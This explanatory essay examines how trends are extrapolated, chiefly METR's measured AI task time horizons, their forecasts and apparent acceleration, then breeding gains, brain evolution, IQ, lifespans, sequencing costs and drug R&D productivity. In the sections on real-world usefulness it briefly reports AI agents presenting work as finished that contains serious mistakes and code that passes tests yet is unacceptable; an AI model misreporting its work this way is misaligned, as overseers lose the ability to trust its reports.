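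A ceiling helps predict when a trend will slow only if its level is roughly known. Raising the estimated ceiling tenfold postpones the slowdown by 3.3 doublings, or nearly seven years for a quantity that doubles every two years. If physicists knew the limit on such a quantity only to within a factor of a million, the date would be uncertain by 40 years. Lohn and Musser could estimate their crossing date much more precisely because they could put a figure on US GDP, and their trend was so fast that a fourfold error in that figure would have moved the date by only about seven months.

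## The doubling of task length in AI, tested against new data

Transistor counts and training compute measure the inputs to AI systems, not what the systems can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of output, the length of the software tasks that each new AI model can complete. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters soon extended the trend, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against newer data. The data also help show whether the doubling continued, whether it sped up, and whether it measures useful work.

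### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who are hired to finish each task as fast as they can and have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

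Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and α and β are constants that METR estimates for each model. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. The model's time horizon is the task length at that point:

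h = 2^(α/β).

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between those two lengths, task length doubles 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling therefore cut the odds by about a third on average.

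Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, keeps the models that led the field when they came out, and fits a straight line to find the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

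### Did the doubling continue?

METR's March 2025 paper predicted that within five years, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months per doubling.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a shorter-range prediction on 14 January 2026. The longest time horizon of any AI model was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, as Cotra recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Cotra's median was 24 hours because progress might recently have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

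In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the central figure literally. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

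That same month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth might already be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and put its midpoint, or inflection point, at 6 June 2025. METR had found no sign of a slowdown in much the same data.

The two results differ largely because the fits weight errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. Estimating a five-minute horizon as ten minutes gives a squared error of 25, while missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% gives about 300. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the first five years hardly affect it.

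Those last few models had horizons of 94 minutes in April 2025, 138 in August and 173 in November. Plotted in minutes, this looks like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. But growth from 94 to 173 minutes in seven months also matches a doubling time of about eight months, close to METR's trend.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes (3.3 hours). Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in Ge and colleagues' data, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger test, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. METR changed its tasks between these two measurements, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising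 the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.2 hours, still just below the interval for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which an AI's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for its basic abilities and one for reasoning (working through a problem in steps before answering). They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They tested both models only on the data used to fit them, and their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They described continued exponential growth as plausible and said that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could sustain it, so rapid progress in late 2026 counts against the predicted plateau but doesn't refute the idea behind it.

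METR rejects a logistic fit because the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. Its own test also has a limit. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by spring 2026 it had few left. When it added Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling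 time is about 3.6 months.

| Forecast or measurement | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | at most about 3 hours |
| Long-run trend | just under 20 hours |
| Cotra, January (median) | 24 hours |
| Cotra, after the February measurement | over 100 hours |
| METR's November update | about 40 hours |

The doubling continued, and the single S-curve forecast was off by more than a factor of ten. Cotra's two forecasts are harder to grade. A 40-hour horizon is 1.7 times the January median and near the top of the original range, but changing the tasks can move a horizon by nearly that much, as GPT-5's 55% rise shows. The revised guess of over 100 hours looks too high so far.

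AI progress is well ahead of METR's forecast for month-long tasks. Two more doublings would take the task horizon from 40 hours to a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2027, nearly three years before METR's deadline.

### Did it speed up?

In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It then recalculated the doubling time over three periods.

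| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time gets shorter in later periods with both the old and new tasks, so the change of tasks did not create the speed-up. The speed-up is larger with the new tasks, either because they exaggerate it or because the old tasks hid some of it. The two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks than on the old ones, while later models scored higher, which makes the trend line steeper. The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because METR had to keep its old estimates for models from before 2023.

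*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about this revision, estimated the new pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had calculated for the period since 2024. METR's horizons therefore show that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024, but they do not clearly show that it sped up again in 2026.

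The February measurement had seemed to show faster doubling, since its estimate of 12 hours was twice that for the leading model two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained why the measurement was inconclusive. At the old doubling time of 196 days, Claude Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about seven hours, which was within its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR also warned that the estimate was very noisy.

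Better evidence of a recent speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

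METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. The researchers ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If that feedback is strong, the growth rate will rise as the technology improves, just as it rose with population in von Foerster's equation, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale will underestimate progress.

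Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Even Cotra said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. METR gave little weight to some of the evidence it saw, such as informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Employees put little effort into their answers, and one person's speed-up need not speed up the whole company.

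Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that data from released models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with the same growth rate before and after, but he argues that three unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. The distinction matters for extrapolation because a jump raises every later forecast by the same factor, while a steeper slope raises distant forecasts much more than near ones.

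METR acknowledges that its starting period may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of Anthropic's gain may also have come from catching up with competitors. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the best publicly available models, which METR's time horizons track, improve at the same rate as before. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

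The horizon could also accelerate because long tasks are easier to divide. Cotra notes that a month-long software project splits fairly well among several people, while an hour of debugging does not. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing it. Its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A METR colleague has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, so that a project would count as difficult only if adding people could not shorten it.

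### What a doubling of the horizon means

The time horizon depends on how well human working time predicts difficulty for an AI, so it is not a physical measurement, even though its unit is the minute. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

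Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 and several of its successors had horizons in this range. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

The overall trend holds after this correction. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's fit for each model uses tasks of every length, so one flat stretch in the relation between length and difficulty has little effect. The steady rise appears to be real, but the number of minutes estimated for any one model is less certain.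 Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relation could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the data.

Errors in the human timings also affect levels more than rates if they are proportionally the same for all tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, METR would overstate every horizon by a factor of two, which would shift the line upwards without changing its slope. An error confined to long tasks would change the slope. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, they would have added a false doubling to the horizons of only the newest models.

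The choice of 50% success has drawn more criticism. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the May measurement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that a graph based on such a low success rate does not address reliability. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 supports him, since if it held up to 99% success, the model's horizon would be about seven seconds. METR replies that an accurate 99% figure would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. It also finds that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. According to Naam, the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

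### Does it measure useful work?

Naam mainly objects that AI is far less capable in real research than on METR's tasks. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimates the horizons METR's test would give the same models, using a rule of thumb based on their scores on a general index of AI ability. These estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

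METR expected such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A job that METR would count as ten hours could appear in a company's records as one hour, which would explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of three or four. Messiness could plausibly explain the rest, since METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code it examined, even though that code had passed its tests.

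The November update included some tasks whose results are harder to check. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding and mathematics may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

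METR largely agrees with Naam about the level of the real-world horizon. They disagree more about its growth, which Naam argues is far slower than the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for its agents on research tasks of two lengths.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

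Success rates at least doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's formula to these percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 but faster than its original seven. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and a half. This is a rough calculation from two task lengths, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than either. Still, it suggests that Naam and METR can both be right about growth, since he compares horizons at 80% success and METR's headline figure uses 50%.

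The two horizons diverge because success came to depend less on length. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by a little over a third. As agents get better at long tasks, more of their remaining failures must have other causes, such as an unclear request or the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. From August to October, they completed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

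An agent with a short horizon can still be useful. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, the median was 40%. The researchers still have to supervise the agents closely, because work that an agent reports as finished can contain serious mistakes.

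The date when AI can complete tasks of a given length can shift by more than a decade depending on how reliable it must be. If the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month in mid-2029, within the five years that METR allowed in March 2025. At 80% success, the same calculation gives a date around 2041. Neither date is a serious forecast, because both are based on figures for only two months in a single year.

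## How fast living things and biotechnology improve

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while traits that breeders select in plants and animals more often grow linearly. Hawking's 2001 comparison included no rate of improvement for biology. Biologists, psychologists and demographers have measured several such rates, and some biotechnologies have also improved exponentially.

### The breeder's equation

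Breeders improve a crop by letting only the best plants reproduce. The gain in the next generation follows the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from the added-up effects of their genes, which parents pass on reliably. The rest comes from soil, weather and particular combinations of genes, which break up when plants breed.

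Suppose a field of maize averages 11% protein, and a breeder sows seed only from plants that average 13%. The selection differential is 2 percentage points. With a heritability of 0.4, the next crop gains 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and averages 11.8%. If the breeder repeats this with the same differential, the following crops average 12.6%, 13.4% and so on.

The spread between individuals limits the gain in each generation, because the best plants can exceed the average only as far as the variation allows. The population's current average does not appear in the equation, so if the spread stays the same, the gain does too, and growth is linear. If the spread widened in proportion to the average, each generation would gain a fixed percentage and growth would be exponential.

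Selection could use up the variation, since a favoured gene no longer makes one plant better than another once every plant carries it. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, explains that the equation strictly predicts only one generation, and that forecasting further requires knowing the effect and frequency of every gene involved. Breeders avoid needing these details by using a model by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which assumes infinitely many genes with infinitesimally small effects. Under this assumption, selection can move the average a long way while barely changing the frequency of any one gene.

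Hill calls Fisher's model biologically unrealistic but finds that it works well enough. It fitted data on 50 generations of selection almost as well as models with more realistic genes, and the large genetic gains in the milk yield of American Holstein cows are also consistent with it. In mice, the fit was excellent for one line in which body fat changed fourfold but rather poor for feed intake in another line.

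### A century of maize

The longest test began in 1896, when breeders at the University of Illinois started selecting maize for protein and oil, at one generation a year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations. The starting population had 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. Selection for protein produced one line with 32% and another with 4%, while selection for oil produced one line with 20% and another with 1%.

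*The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early progress report, recorded a rise in the high line's protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in up to seventeen years. If the rise took all seventeen years, the average gain was 0.23 percentage points a year. A straight-line forecast from those figures gives 34% after 100 generations, close to the actual 32%, while an exponential forecast gives 67%, about twice the actual figure. The average gain after the first seventeen years was only about a tenth lower than before, although two measurements cannot show that the path between them was straight.

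Linear extrapolation fails for the low-protein line. Its protein content had fallen to 7.71% by the 1915 report. At that pace it would have reached zero after about 58 generations, but it levelled off at around 4%. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt to a physiological limit, and the halt in the low-oil line to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts. The high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations, but they must eventually stop too, since a kernel cannot be all protein.

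When breeders reversed the direction of selection in the low lines at generation 48, oil and protein rose again quickly, so the lines had not run out of genetic variation. The number of genes involved helps explain this. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil between the high and low lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. New mutations probably added variation as well.

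Human generations last about 25 years, so the same gain per generation would take about 25 times as long in people as in maize. Maize breeders also chose every parent.

### The growth of the human brain

Natural selection has enlarged the brains of human ancestors far more slowly. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the volume inside the skull at about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, about three million years ago, and at 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. The volume roughly tripled, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings, so the doubling time was about 3 / 1.58 ≈ 1.9 million years.

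The estimated doubling time of human brain size depends on where the record begins. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* starts about seven million years ago, with ancestors whose brains were around 350 cubic centimetres, and gives a peak of 1,499 in the late Old Stone Age. That is roughly fourfold growth, or a doubling about every 3.3 million years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 fossils covering the last 3.2 million years. The fitted line implies a doubling time of 1.7 million years, or 1.8 million if the fossils are first grouped into 100,000-year periods. At that rate, average brain size grows by about 15 cubic millimetres per generation.

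Gingerich's main concern is that the measured speed of evolution depends on the interval over which it is measured. He calculated the rate of change between nearly every pair of dates in the series, 4,747 pairs in all. If brains had grown steadily, the rate would be the same over any interval. If they had changed at random, like the costs in Farmer and Lafond's model, increases and decreases would partly cancel. Over an interval 100 times as long, the net change would then be only ten times as large, so the rate would be ten times lower. If brain size had fluctuated around a fixed value, the rate would be 100 times lower. In the fossil data it was about 27 times lower, which lies between random change and no lasting change.

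Gingerich's relationship, extended down to a single generation, gives a change of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 1.5% of brain volume. This matches the median of 814 rates from field studies of living species and is about 1,400 times the long-run rate. If brains had kept growing by 1.5% each generation, they would have doubled in about 1,100 years. Evolution can evidently change a trait quickly, but most of the short-term changes cancelled out, so a rate measured over a few generations is a poor predictor of change over the next million years.

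Brain growth was also uneven over longer periods. Gingerich finds little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. Brains have shrunk slightly since then. The boundaries between these periods are uncertain, partly because the dates of the fossils are uncertain.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a more gradual process, in which brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and grew faster in later species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead emphasises long periods of no change and casts doubt on gradual growth within species as an explanation of the record. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends partly on which fossils belong to which species. Neither account fits a single constant rate, so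 the doubling time of 1.9 million years is an average over very different periods.

### Test scores and lifespans

People can change much faster than their genes. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' IQ scores had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides such gains. Flynn found them by comparing the scores of people who had taken both an old and a new version, and who scored higher against the old norms. Later studies found similar gains in many countries.

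The breeder's equation shows that genes cannot explain the rise in IQ scores. A gain of three points a decade is 7.5 points in a 25-year generation. With a heritability of 0.5, that would require parents who averaged 15 points above the population, as if only the top 38% of people had children. Researchers instead credit longer schooling, better nutrition, better health and more practice with abstract problems, though they disagree about how much each contributed. The gains were much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so they may overstate any rise in general ability.

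The trend reversed in Norway. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores on military conscription tests, which nearly all young men took, rose for men born between 1962 and 1975 and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, which rules out the explanation that less able parents had begun to have more children. The cause was therefore environmental. Denmark and Finland have also recorded declines. In the United States, scores from an online sample of nearly 400,000 adults fell in several kinds of reasoning between 2006 and 2018 but rose in mentally rotating objects. The sample consisted of volunteers, so it is weaker evidence than the Norwegian records.

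Life expectancy rose steadily for much longer. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. It rose from about 45 years, in Sweden, to almost 85, in Japan, in an almost perfectly straight line of 2.4 years a decade. Experts repeatedly announced limits that the record passed, on average, within five years of publication. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin set the limit at 64.75 years, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded.

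This line had several causes. Early gains came mostly from preventing infections in children, and later ones from treating heart disease and other illnesses of old age. In 2009 the demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé excluded some doubtful early data and argued that the record consists of several segments with different slopes.

Progress has since slowed. Oeppen and Vaupel's line, continued from the Japanese figure for 2000, reaches about 90 years in 2024, but the actual record was about 88. The record has risen by roughly 1.5 years a decade since 2000. In 2025, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas forecast life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Compared with the gains for people born between 1900 and 1938, they forecast gains 37–52% slower for those born between 1939 and 2000, with no birth year in the later group averaging 100 years of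 life. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few now die that there is little left to gain. People born in 1980 are only in their mid-forties, so a large advance against ageing could still prove the forecast wrong.

Such a slowdown causes a smaller forecast error when the trend is linear than when it is exponential. Life expectancy growth slowed by over a third, yet after 24 years the earlier trend line was only about two years too high. If a quantity that doubled every two years slowed to doubling every three, a forecast 24 years ahead would be too high by a factor of 16.

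### The cost of reading DNA

Biotechnology has exponential trends that rival those of computing. The best documented is the cost of DNA sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical letters in a genome. From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected costs from the centres it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) gives the full record in dollars per megabase, or million letters.

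| Period | Cost per megabase | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 20 months |
| October 2007 to July 2011 | $397 to $0.12 | 4 months |
| July 2011 to April 2015 | $0.12 to $0.05 | 3 years |
| April to July 2015 | $0.05 to $0.015 | under 2 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $0.015 to $0.006 | 5 years |

For the first six years, the cost of sequencing fell at almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. A forecaster who continued that trend from October 2007 would have expected a cost of about $80 by July 2011. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula, applied to the six yearly changes in the record, gives a 95% range of roughly $33 to $190. The actual cost was 12 cents, nearly 700 times below the central forecast. Their corrections for correlated shocks and a short record would widen the range, but not nearly enough to include the actual cost.

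The sudden fall came from a change of method. Until 2007 the centres read fragments of 500 to 600 letters with a technique descended from Frederick Sanger's work in the 1970s. The new machines read fragments of only 75 to 150 letters, but millions of them at once. The 2015 drop came from a similar change, when the manufacturer Illumina introduced a system that ran many instruments in parallel. The record looks like a series of S-curves, as it does for chip density, and the steps are unusually easy to see.

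People who followed the laboratories had some warning, because the new machines first appeared in 2005 and NHGRI was funding research towards a $1,000 genome. The cost record did not reflect the machines until the centres switched to them.

Extrapolating the fall in DNA sequencing costs would have produced a larger error than failing to predict it. *Sequencing the Connectome*, which proposed using DNA sequencing to map the connections between brain cells, noted that the cost fell a thousandfold between January 2008 and July 2011. It mistakenly counted this period as two and a half years and so put the pace at 15-fold a year. Over the actual three and a half years, the pace was about sevenfold a year. The paper acknowledged that such a pace could not last, but said another hundredfold drop or more in the next few years would be unsurprising. The cost fell eightfold in the next four years and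 twentyfold in total by 2022. Had it kept falling sevenfold a year, reading a human genome would have cost less than a thousandth of a cent by 2022.

Wright's law fits the record somewhat better than a trend over time does. Each doubling of the NHGRI centres' cumulative output, which is also in the record, went with a cost reduction of about 40% before October 2007, 58% from then until July 2011, and 41% after that. Someone who knew in advance how much the centres would produce, and assumed a 40% reduction per doubling throughout, would have overestimated the July 2011 cost by a factor of about 28 instead of nearly 700. But nobody could have known the output in advance, since it rose so fast largely because the new machines were cheap. The output figures also leave out other laboratories and everything before 2001.

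The cost of a whole genome fell less than the cost per letter. Newer methods produce shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so laboratories need to read each part of the genome more often. NHGRI assumed six readings with the old method and 30 with the new one. At $5,292 per megabase, reading a genome of 3,000 megabases six times cost $95 million in 2001. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives NHGRI's figure for 2022 as $525. That is a 180,000-fold reduction, compared with nearly 900,000-fold per letter. For most of the period, these genome costs were calculated rather than actually incurred, since the centres sequenced few whole human genomes before 2009.

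Sequencing prices have continued to fall since NHGRI's record ended. Illumina (2025) put the price of a genome at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in August 2025. In February 2026 Element Biosciences introduced a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $100, according to Front Line Genomics. Albert reports in *The $60 genome and the commoditization of NGS* that Ultima Genomics had announced a $60 genome by October. If the price fell from $1,000 to $60 in eleven years, it halved every 2.7 years on average, faster than NHGRI's centres managed after 2015 but slower than Moore's law. The comparison is rough, because NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they count and that a price can be above or below the cost.

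NHGRI's figures exclude most of the work of interpreting a sequence. Human Longevity (2026) charges the public $599 for genome sequencing with an interpretation of the results, ten times Ultima's price for the sequence alone.

### Cheaper tools and dearer drugs

Drug companies were among the most eager users of cheap sequencing, yet new drugs became much more expensive to develop. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", after Moore spelled backwards. That rate gives 6.7 halvings in sixty years, so a dollar of research in 2010 yielded about a hundredth as many new drugs as a dollar in 1950, after inflation.

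Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that drug approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug rose. Chip companies likewise needed many more researchers to keep transistor counts doubling on schedule.

Approvals are a crude measure of output. A covid vaccine counts the same as a drug that barely improves on its predecessor, and regulators in the 1960s demanded less evidence than they do now. But financial figures also show a decline. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, and research spending now exceeds profits.

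Scannell considers the industry's own successes the most important cause. When a drug's patent expires, generic versions work just as well and often cost about a tenth as much. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and more than nine-tenths today. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat cheap, effective older ones, so companies turn to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

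Those diseases are also the ones for which laboratory tests are worst at predicting how patients will respond. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure respond to drugs much as people do, so tests on them found good drugs. Those drugs later became the generics that discouraged further research. Researchers still use the poor tests, partly because they have nothing better. Companies have also given up some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried drugs on patients with a freedom that would now be unacceptable.

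A less predictive test can cancel the benefit of testing candidates a hundred times faster. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the candidates' real effects in patients, and both follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score 3.2 standard deviations above average. As in the breeder's equation, only part of that lead is real, so the candidate's expected effect is 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.3 standard deviations above average. Testing 100,000 candidates raises the top score to 4.4 and the expected effect to about 1.8. If the correlation meanwhile falls to 0.3, the expected effect drops back to 1.3.

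This explanation fits the contrast between tools and results, because sequencing, chemistry and automated screening all made candidates cheaper to find but did not make it much easier to tell which would work. It is hard to verify directly, because a test's quality becomes clear only after many of the candidates it selected have reached patients. Scannell argues that companies invest too little in better tests because, once a trial has publicly shown that a treatment works, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the test behind it. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on laboratory models that almost everyone involved thought inadequate. In 2023 Scannell also expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect, because inadequate laboratory models produce poor data for training it.

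The decline stopped around 2010. Yearly approvals have since roughly doubled, and approvals per dollar have recovered modestly. Scannell connects the recovery partly to genetics. When a fault in one gene causes a disease, researchers can identify patients with that fault and build a laboratory model that shares it. Many such diseases are rare, so each new drug could now benefit fewer patients. Modern genetic methods have been much less useful for common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

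## Why a biological rate and a hardware rate cannot be compared directly

The growth rates of brains and chips can both be expressed in doublings per year. Human brain volume doubled every 1.9 million years, or 0.00000053 times a year, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or 0.5 times a year. By this measure, transistor counts have grown about 950,000 times as fast as brain volume.

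A ratio that large looks decisive, but it depends on which biological rate goes into it.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Chips' rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain volume | 1.9 million years | 0.00000053 | 950,000 |
| Protein in the Illinois high-protein maize | 64 years on average | 0.016 | 32 |
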